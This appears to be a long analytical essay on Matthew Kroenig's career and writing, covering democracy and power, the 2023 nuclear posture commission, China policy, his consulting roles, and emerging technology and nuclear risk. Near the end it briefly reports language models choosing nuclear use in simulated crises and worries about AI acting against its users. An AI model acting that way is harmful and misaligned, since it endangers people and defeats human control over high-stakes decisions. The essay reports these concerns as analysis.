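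Several of these states fit the word "democracy" poorly. Athens excluded women and kept slaves, a closed group of noble families governed Venice, and only a small minority of British men could vote during the wars with France. Kroenig answers that each state was more open than its rival. That is a reasonable way to compare two governments, but Venice and eighteenth-century Britain are better evidence for the benefits of secure property and limits on rulers, which a state can have without mass elections, than for the benefits of democracy as most readers understand it.

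The outcomes are also less uniform than the thesis suggests. Athens lost the Peloponnesian War to Sparta in 404 BC, after its assembly voted for a disastrous expedition to Sicily. Rome reached its greatest extent under emperors. A study that begins with famous republics tends to miss autocracies that dominated their regions for centuries, such as the Ottoman Empire and several Chinese dynasties.

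The statistics since 1816 should help with that problem because they do not depend on a choice of cases. But Britain and the United States account for most of the years in which a democracy was the leading power, and they had much in common besides elections, including protection by sea from most invaders. The sample is therefore small, despite its thousands of yearly observations. The ranking also depends on how one measures power. The Composite Index of National Capability, widely used by political scientists, counts population, steel, energy use and military size. It puts the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and China ahead since the mid-1990s. Most analysts think the index overrates large, poor countries, so these rankings count against the index as much as against Kroenig's argument.

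Scholars have debated the military advantage of democracies the longest. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won about three-quarters of their wars since 1816, and more than nine in ten of those they started. Alexander Downes re-examined the data in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), adding wars that ended in a draw and separating states that joined a war late from those that were attacked. He found that democracies were then no longer significantly more likely to win. The evidence for an economic advantage is stronger. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. That average is compatible with a few autocracies growing very fast, as China did for four decades.

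Kroenig expected China's growth to slow as its leaders tightened their control of the economy. His forecast has held up fairly well so far. According to World Bank figures, China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to under two-thirds in 2024, measured at market exchange rates. A weaker Chinese currency and higher American inflation explain part of the fall, and China's economy is larger than America's when adjusted for local prices. China also makes most of the world's batteries and electric cars, which counts somewhat against the claim that autocracies struggle to innovate.

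Kroenig thinks the rivalry with China is urgent even if autocracy holds the country back. He and Jeffrey Cimmino, a colleague at the Council, summed up this view in the title of a *Foreign Policy* article that December, "China Is Both Weak and Dangerous". A state can do great damage while losing a long competition, particularly if it has nuclear weapons.

### Two nuclear peers

In December 2021, Congress created the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States. The leaders of both parties chose its twelve members, including Kroenig. The Council's 2023 announcement dates his appointment to May 2022, while his current biography gives 2021–2023, probably counting from the law that set up the commission. Madelyn Creedon, a former Democratic official, chaired it, and the former Republican senator Jon Kyl was vice chair. Other members included Franklin Miller, a veteran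 of Pentagon nuclear planning, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START arms control treaty with Russia. All twelve endorsed the final report, *America's Strategic Posture* (October 2023), so no part of it can be credited to Kroenig alone.

The commission concluded that the United States would soon face two nuclear peers for the first time. Russia already had an arsenal about the size of America's. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had more than 500 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States had settled its plans for new missiles, submarines and bombers around 2010, when relations with Russia were better and China's arsenal was small. The commission called those plans necessary but not sufficient. It wanted the United States to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and to defeat both if deterrence failed. Without enough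 conventional forces for two wars, the commission said, the country would have to rely more on nuclear weapons.

The commission's recommendations included preparing to put stored warheads back on existing missiles, designing the new Sentinel land-based missile to carry several warheads, buying more bombers and submarines than planned, and deploying more nuclear weapons suited to regional wars in Europe and Asia. It gave no target for the total number of warheads. It discussed emerging technology only briefly, saying the United States should stay at the forefront of fields such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing and the analysis of very large datasets, both to avoid being surprised by a rival and to improve its own forces.

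Whether the United States needs more nuclear weapons to face two peers depends on what the weapons are for. American planners aim many of them at the other side's nuclear forces. China has recently built more than 300 missile silos. If destroying each one with reasonable confidence takes two warheads, the silos alone would require more than 600 of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START then allowed. If the purpose is only to guarantee devastating retaliation, the silos don't increase the number of weapons needed, because American submarines would survive an attack by either peer or both.

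Charles Glaser, who had reviewed Kroenig's 2018 book, argued for the smaller requirement with James Acton and Steve Fetter in *Foreign Affairs* a week before the commission reported. They argued that the existing arsenal could deter both rivals and that planning to destroy Chinese silos would encourage China to build more. Glaser and Kroenig had the same disagreement over nuclear superiority, but this time it involved two rivals instead of one. The commission did not settle the disagreement, but it rejected a strategy of threatening cities, partly on legal and moral grounds, and so accepted the larger set of targets.

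The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, read the report as a call for a broad build-up that could feed an arms race. Another weakness was that the commission did not say what its additions would cost on top of the existing nuclear plans, which the Congressional Budget Office had put at $756 billion for 2023–2032. In 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for Sentinel alone by 81 per cent, to about $141 billion.

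The Biden administration at first resisted the conclusion. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in June 2023 that the United States did not need more nuclear weapons than its rivals combined. A year later Pranay Vaddi, the senior White House official for arms control, said the country might need to increase the number it deployed in the coming years. The legal limit on such an increase ended when New START expired in February 2026.

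### A Republican programme for China

Kroenig addressed his next book, *We Win, They Lose* (2024), to his own party. He wrote it with Dan Negrea, a Council colleague who had worked in Trump's State Department, and the title comes from Ronald Reagan's summary of how the Cold War should end. Kroenig and Negrea argued that Republicans agreed on foreign policy more than their public quarrels suggested. They proposed a "Trump–Reagan fusion" that combined Reagan's belief in military strength and American ideals with Trump's demands that trade be fair as well as free and that allies pay more for their own defence.

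Kroenig and Negrea described the rivalry with China as a new cold war that the United States should aim to win. They called for more military spending, a stronger defence of Taiwan and less dependence on Chinese suppliers, and wanted to limit trade and investment that help China's armed forces. They discussed their book at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, in March 2024 with Rebeccah Heinrichs, who had served with Kroenig on the posture commission.

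Critics of this approach object mainly to the goal. Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, two other Republicans, called for victory over China in *Foreign Affairs* that spring. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in the Biden White House, replied that the United States had no reliable way to change China's political system and that trying would make Beijing treat every dispute as a threat to its survival. Kroenig had reasoned similarly about Iran in 2012, when he wanted Washington to promise that a strike would leave the regime in place. He and Negrea could answer that victory means leaving the Communist Party unable or unwilling to threaten American interests, not necessarily overthrowing it, though Chinese leaders may not see much difference.

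The fusion also hides a conflict over allies. In *The Return of Great Power Rivalry*, reliable alliances are one of the main reasons to expect the United States to win. In 2025 Trump put tariffs on most American allies and openly sought control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. Such pressure may get allies to spend more on defence, and many European governments have raised their budgets. But it also gives allies reason to doubt that the United States will keep its promises, which weakens the advantage the earlier book described.

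Shortly before the 2024 election, Kroenig and Michael Waltz, then a Republican congressman, wrote in *The Economist* that in a second term Trump should quickly end the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and concentrate on China. Waltz became Trump's national security adviser in January 2025 and lost the post that May. In February 2025, Kroenig testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security about Chinese investment in ports in the Western Hemisphere. The administration did not stay focused on China, and a year later the United States was at war with Iran, using ships and missiles it would also need to defend Taiwan.

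### Private advice and public roles since 2026

Kroenig gave up the leadership of the Scowcroft Center in the summer of 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Scowcroft Center Commentary, Analysis, & Reports* still listed him as vice president and senior director on May 27, when he spoke to NPR about Trump's effort to bring more countries into the Abraham Accords, which normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states. By September the Council listed him as a senior fellow.

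On October 22, Mike Pompeo, Trump's former CIA director and secretary of state, announced the launch of CNQ Global Advisors, with himself as chairman and Kroenig as president. In an interview for Fox News Radio's *Mike Pompeo* (2026), Pompeo said that the firm would help American and foreign companies manage political risk and understand how their supply chains fit into world affairs. Brian Bulatao, a former under secretary of state, is vice chairman, and the senior advisers include the former diplomats Elliott Abrams and Kurt Volker.

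One early client was the oil and gas company Zenith Energy. Five days after the launch, it told investors in *Hon Michael R. Pompeo appointed as Advisor* that it had hired CNQ to support a claim of about $573 million against Tunisia. Zenith's British subsidiaries are pursuing the claim before the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes. The company said it was open to a settlement, and CNQ's role is to seek one, drawing on its members' experience in diplomacy.

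Kroenig also sits on the advisory committee of the Export-Import Bank, the federal agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. The bank's biography of him still lists his old Council title, which suggests that he joined before the change. The committee advises on policy and does not approve loans, but Kroenig also sells advice to companies and writes a column in *Foreign Policy*. He has to keep those interests separate, and readers of the column have a reason to know about his clients.

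Kroenig is also Henry Kissinger's literary representative. He manages access to the vast collection of personal papers Kissinger left when he died in 2023, so Kroenig's decisions will affect what historians can write about American diplomacy in the 1970s.

The Council's biographies of Kroenig list among his honours the Pentagon award for the work on terrorism and *Politico*'s description of him as "one of Washington's most prolific foreign policy wonks". The Council's earlier senior-fellow biography and the Export-Import Bank's page also say that a 2019 study in *Perspectives on Politics* ranked him among the 25 most cited political scientists of his generation. They appear to name the wrong journal, since the study that fits is "The Political Science 400" by Hannah June Kim and Bernard Grofman, published in April 2019 in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, another journal of the American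 Political Science Association. Kim and Grofman counted Google Scholar citations for faculty at American departments that award doctorates, and compared scholars by subfield, gender and the period in which they received their PhDs. "Generation" therefore means people who finished graduate school at about the same time as Kroenig. The counts include citations from scholars who think the cited work is mistaken.

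## Emerging technology and artificial intelligence in Kroenig's writing, 2015–2026

Kroenig's interest in new technology grew out of his research on nuclear suppliers. By 2015 he was asking what would happen if a country could download designs for enrichment equipment and make the parts itself, without another government's help. By 2021 he was writing about artificial intelligence, hypersonic missiles and drones, and his main worry had shifted from the spread of nuclear weapons to the chance that a regional war would turn nuclear.

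### Printing the parts of a nuclear programme

Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, warned that 3-D printing would make nuclear weapons easier to acquire and harder to detect. A 3-D printer builds an object layer by layer, following a digital build file. Volpe and Kroenig compared building a bomb to a giant jigsaw puzzle in which getting the pieces is one of the hardest parts. A gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed, needs precisely made components, and an order for them tends to alert export officials and intelligence agencies. A build file, however, can be emailed across a border, and they argued that with the right file a country could print many of the specialised parts quickly and cheaply, with little technical skill, before anyone noticed.

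They wanted governments to act before the technology matured, through expert working groups backed by national leaders. Marco Fey of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, discussing their technical proposals, lists build files that work only once, printers that carry an identity number and mark what they make, and technical thresholds for bringing printers under export controls. Kroenig told a panel at the Carnegie Endowment that protecting build files was critical, and Exchange Monitor compared one of the options, a self-destructing file, to a prop from *Mission: Impossible*. Such a file would prevent a customer from passing on a design it had bought legally, but would not stop a government that wrote its own file.

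Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, agreed that 3-D printing was changing proliferation but pointed to controls that already applied and obstacles that remained. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, later made a broader case for doubt. He argued that after acquiring a technology, a country still has to make it work, fit it into an existing programme and survive other governments' efforts to stop it. Files and machines do not carry tacit knowledge, the kind engineers learn by practice and cannot write down.

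Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. The main evidence is the A. Q. Khan network, which should have been a hard case for that conclusion. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a centrifuge that its European designers had already abandoned. Pakistan needed about six years to get its version working, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Iran and Libya inherited the difficult design. Because all the customers used the same parts, American and British intelligence learned what to look for, and by 2000 they knew that Khan was supplying Libya. Montgomery's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kroenig's finding that states which receive sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to get the bomb, although that finding is an average over many transfers and could hold even if Khan's customers did badly.

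Printed centrifuges would leave many of the same clues as ordinary ones. A hall full of them gives off as much heat, and orders for certain metal powders could replace orders for aluminium tubes as a warning sign. Montgomery found no evidence that printing had yet increased the risk of proliferation, and he thought it would mostly help states that already have nuclear weapons and advanced industries. AI might speed up the design of centrifuge parts, but it might also help analysts find the plants. In one trial, however, a system that searched news articles missed known proliferation risks. The evidence so far supports Montgomery's view more than the 2015 warning, but Volpe and Kroenig were writing about a future danger, and Montgomery leaves open how far better AI could make up for a shortage of skilled engineers.

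### From the spread of weapons to the balance of power

Three years later, Kroenig wrote about a different danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with Bharath Gopalaswamy, a colleague at the Atlantic Council. They thought new technology could cause a nuclear war by upsetting the balance of power between nuclear-armed states. This was a simpler path to war than the one most analysts were studying, which was the effect of new technology on nuclear forces. That April, for example, Lohn and Geist (2018) had argued in the same magazine, in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

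Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, developed this into a full argument. He began with the view he wanted to dispute. According to Kroenig, scholars including Keir Lieber, Daryl Press, James Acton and Caitlin Talmadge worried that new weapons would threaten second-strike forces. For example, if cyberattacks and conventional hypersonic missiles disabled 90 of a state's 100 nuclear missiles, and laser defences stopped nine of the other ten, only one would get through. Either side might then have a reason to fire first. Some of these scholars also worried about attacks on satellites and computer networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and about leaders having less time to decide. Either could lead a government to believe mistakenly that a nuclear attack had begun.

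Kroenig raised three objections. First, he called it a false dilemma to say that a state must use its weapons or lose them. A frightened leader has other options, such as dispersing mobile launchers or making concessions, and starting a nuclear war is the most dangerous choice available. This is a good argument against expecting a deliberate first strike. It is weaker against the risk of mistakes, because dispersing launchers and raising alert levels create more opportunities for mistakes, and a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air has fewer options.

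His second objection comes from the bargaining model of war, in which states fight because they disagree about who would win or doubt that a settlement would last. Evenly matched states find it harder to tell who would win, so Kroenig argued that clear nuclear superiority may be safer than parity. Theorists of stability could answer that they never required parity, only forces that can survive an attack. China has deterred the United States with roughly 600 warheads against 3,700, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The bargaining model also predicts that a state which expects to fall behind may prefer to fight now, which is a problem for Kroenig because it applies to American gains as well as Chinese ones. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon put Taiwan permanently out of their reach, they would have a reason to attack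 before then.

Third, he complained that scholars treated states as interchangeable "black boxes" and rarely named them. This is only partly fair, since one of the works he cites, by Tong Zhao, is about how China perceives hypersonic weapons, and Talmadge had argued in 2019 that technology alone is rarely enough to make a war escalate.

### From a local advantage to nuclear war

Kroenig's alternative depends on what each state wants. "Bakers and arsonists employ fire in their crafts to strikingly different ends," he wrote. He classed the United States and its allies as status quo powers that would use new weapons to deter attacks and keep the order they lead, and Russia and China as revisionist powers that would use them to change it.

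His historical evidence is a count from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. If that pattern holds for revisionist powers in general, it matters a great deal who gets the new weapons. The count supports the claim that political aims drive crises. It is weaker evidence about the effect of technology, because the Soviet Union started many of these crises while it was well behind in nuclear weapons, so an advantage evidently did not prompt them. Deciding who started a crisis is also a matter of judgement. Moscow put missiles in Cuba in 1962, but the United States had already put missiles in Turkey and backed an invasion of Cuba.

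In Kroenig's account of how nuclear war could start, a state 3D-prints large numbers of cheap drones and uses AI to direct them in swarms. In a brief for the Biden administration, Kroenig, Massa and Piliero named Taiwan as a place where China might use them. China would first use cyberattacks and strikes on satellites to stop Taiwanese and American commanders from seeing what was happening or talking to their forces. The swarms would then use up Taiwan's air defence missiles and clear the way for a landing. Once ashore, China would protect its gains with autonomous mines and directed-energy weapons (lasers or microwaves). It would aim for a fait accompli, taking the island before help could arrive.

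An American president would have to choose between fighting a nuclear-armed state to retake the island and accepting its loss, with every other ally watching. Kroenig thought the pressure to fight would be very strong. If war followed, the losing side might use a few nuclear weapons to force a halt. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, raised the possibility of answering such an attack with low-yield weapons, and nobody could be sure the exchange would stop there. In *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) likewise saw an escalating regional war as the setting in which new technology could most affect nuclear decisions.

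The first step is the most doubtful, because drones also help defenders, and an invasion fleet crossing more than 100 kilometres of open water is a very good target for them. Kroenig based his description of the swarm on an article by the strategist T. X. Hammes subtitled "How Converging Technology Strengthens Small Powers". Kroenig could reply that Chinese leaders need only believe they have an advantage, and he did allow that they might be wrong. European governments made a similar mistake before 1914, when they expected railways and fast-firing artillery to favour the attacker.

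### What the article says about AI

Kroenig discussed AI as one of several military technologies and described two main uses for it. It could control autonomous weapons, which might make leaders more willing to go to war because fewer of their own soldiers would die. It could also sort through large amounts of data to find and track enemy forces. Both effects apply to status quo powers as well as revisionist ones. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, with AI helping to track and sort them. Kroenig had expected status quo powers to use new weapons against countries like Iran. He found it "extremely difficult to imagine" that they would attack Russia or China, though Chinese planners have presumably studied the war.

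In 2021 Kroenig thought the United States had important advantages in AI, including the best universities, while China had more data to train its systems, fewer ethical constraints and a lead in facial recognition. China had also tested the first quantum satellite and carried out more hypersonic tests than any other country. By late 2026 American companies had the strongest AI models, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. China's surveillance data has mattered less than Kroenig expected, since developers train language models largely on text from the open internet. Computing power has mattered more, and the founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised Washington in 2025, called American chip controls the company's biggest constraint, according to CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025).

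That makes one of Kroenig's policy proposals look better than the comparison behind it. He wanted democracies to invest more in new technology, deny it to Russia and China through export controls, and negotiate arms control mainly to preserve the existing balance of power. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reported that the Trump administration loosened the policy in December 2025 by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. In April 2026 a House committee advanced several new export control bills. Congress was also considering a Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips were still where they were supposed to be.

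The effectiveness of such controls is uncertain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, found that those controls leaked, strained alliances and became harder to enforce as the list of banned goods grew. It judged China to be better than the Soviet Union at evading controls. CNAS answers that the chip controls were meant to slow China down, not stop it. A delay may be enough for Kroenig's purposes, provided that the United States and its allies use the time to strengthen their defences in Asia.

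The arms control proposal is the hardest to carry out, because China has little reason to sign an agreement designed to keep it behind. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is also unequal because it lets only five states keep nuclear weapons, but the others got access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. Kroenig did not say what the United States would offer China in return.

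### Fear and accidents

The distinction between status quo and revisionist powers helps only if rivals can recognise good intentions. A state that arms for its own protection can make another feel less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* cites HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that set off a naval race with Germany in the 1900s. Britain was the status quo power. Kroenig could point out that the race turned dangerous because Germany wanted to overturn Britain's position, but Britain's lead did not persuade Germany to stop building.

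AI makes intentions even harder to read. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down for safety reasons, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw both the proposal and the opposition to it as ways of containing China. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so it shows what Beijing was willing to have published but may not reflect what its leaders believe. An effort to stay ahead will certainly look like containment if even a proposal to slow down can.

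These fears matter most in the war Kroenig described. To defend Taiwan, American forces would probably attack Chinese missile bases, radars and command posts. Some of China's missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so attacks meant to stop the invasion could also destroy part of its nuclear force. The better American sensors and AI become at finding launchers, the more Chinese commanders would have to fear. Kroenig's regional war therefore raises the danger to second-strike forces that he had played down. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable, still counted that danger among the main risks, along with the spread of these weapons to more countries and their effect on how leaders think in a crisis.

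The risk of nuclear war along Kroenig's path is the chance of a Chinese attack, multiplied by the chance that the United States intervenes and the chance that the war then turns nuclear. With invented figures of 10, 50 and 10 per cent, the risk is 0.5 per cent. An American advantage that halved the chance of an attack would halve this risk, as Kroenig would expect. But if it also made China twice as likely to use nuclear weapons once the war began, the risk would return to 0.5 per cent.

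A nuclear war could start by accident. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported an American missile attack, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided within minutes that the warning was false and did not pass it on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday* treats his decision as a reason to keep human judgement in nuclear command. Hypersonic weapons would leave less time for that judgement. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for confirming an attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and says that weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut it to less than ten. Kroenig mentioned this danger in 2021, but his three objections deal mostly with leaders who choose to start a nuclear war.

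Kroenig's best reply is that the danger of accidents also depends on politics. A false alarm is most dangerous when both sides already expect an attack, as they did in 1983. The British don't worry about a malfunction in a French submarine because they don't expect France to attack. If revisionist powers cause most crises, deterring them should also reduce how often a computer error could be fatal. This is a strong argument for keeping a military advantage, but it gives no reason to reject measures that would make a false alarm less dangerous regardless of which side had the advantage, such as limits on hypersonic missiles.

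### AI since 2021

Kroenig does not appear to have written about AI at length since the 2021 article, or to have set out a detailed view of chip controls or of AI in nuclear command. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gathered assessments from several of its experts, so the piece as a whole can't be read as Kroenig's opinion.

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and American law now calls for keeping a human in the loop. In a King's College London study, language models playing out international crises used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, but AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would hand that decision to AI. It cites a review of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This fits Kroenig's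 view of AI as a tool that leaders use for their own ends.

That view has become harder to hold for AI as a whole. By September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a series of incidents and warnings from researchers had put self-improving AI at the centre of public debate. A system that acts against its users' intentions is dangerous whatever those users want. If American forces came to depend on one, being a status quo power would not protect the United States, and a race to stay ahead of China would leave less time to test the system. Kroenig could reasonably say that the military AI of 2021 mostly recognised images and guided drones, and that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and test its systems properly. That choice would depend on how safe its leaders think the lead is, and in September 2026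 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was arguing that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.
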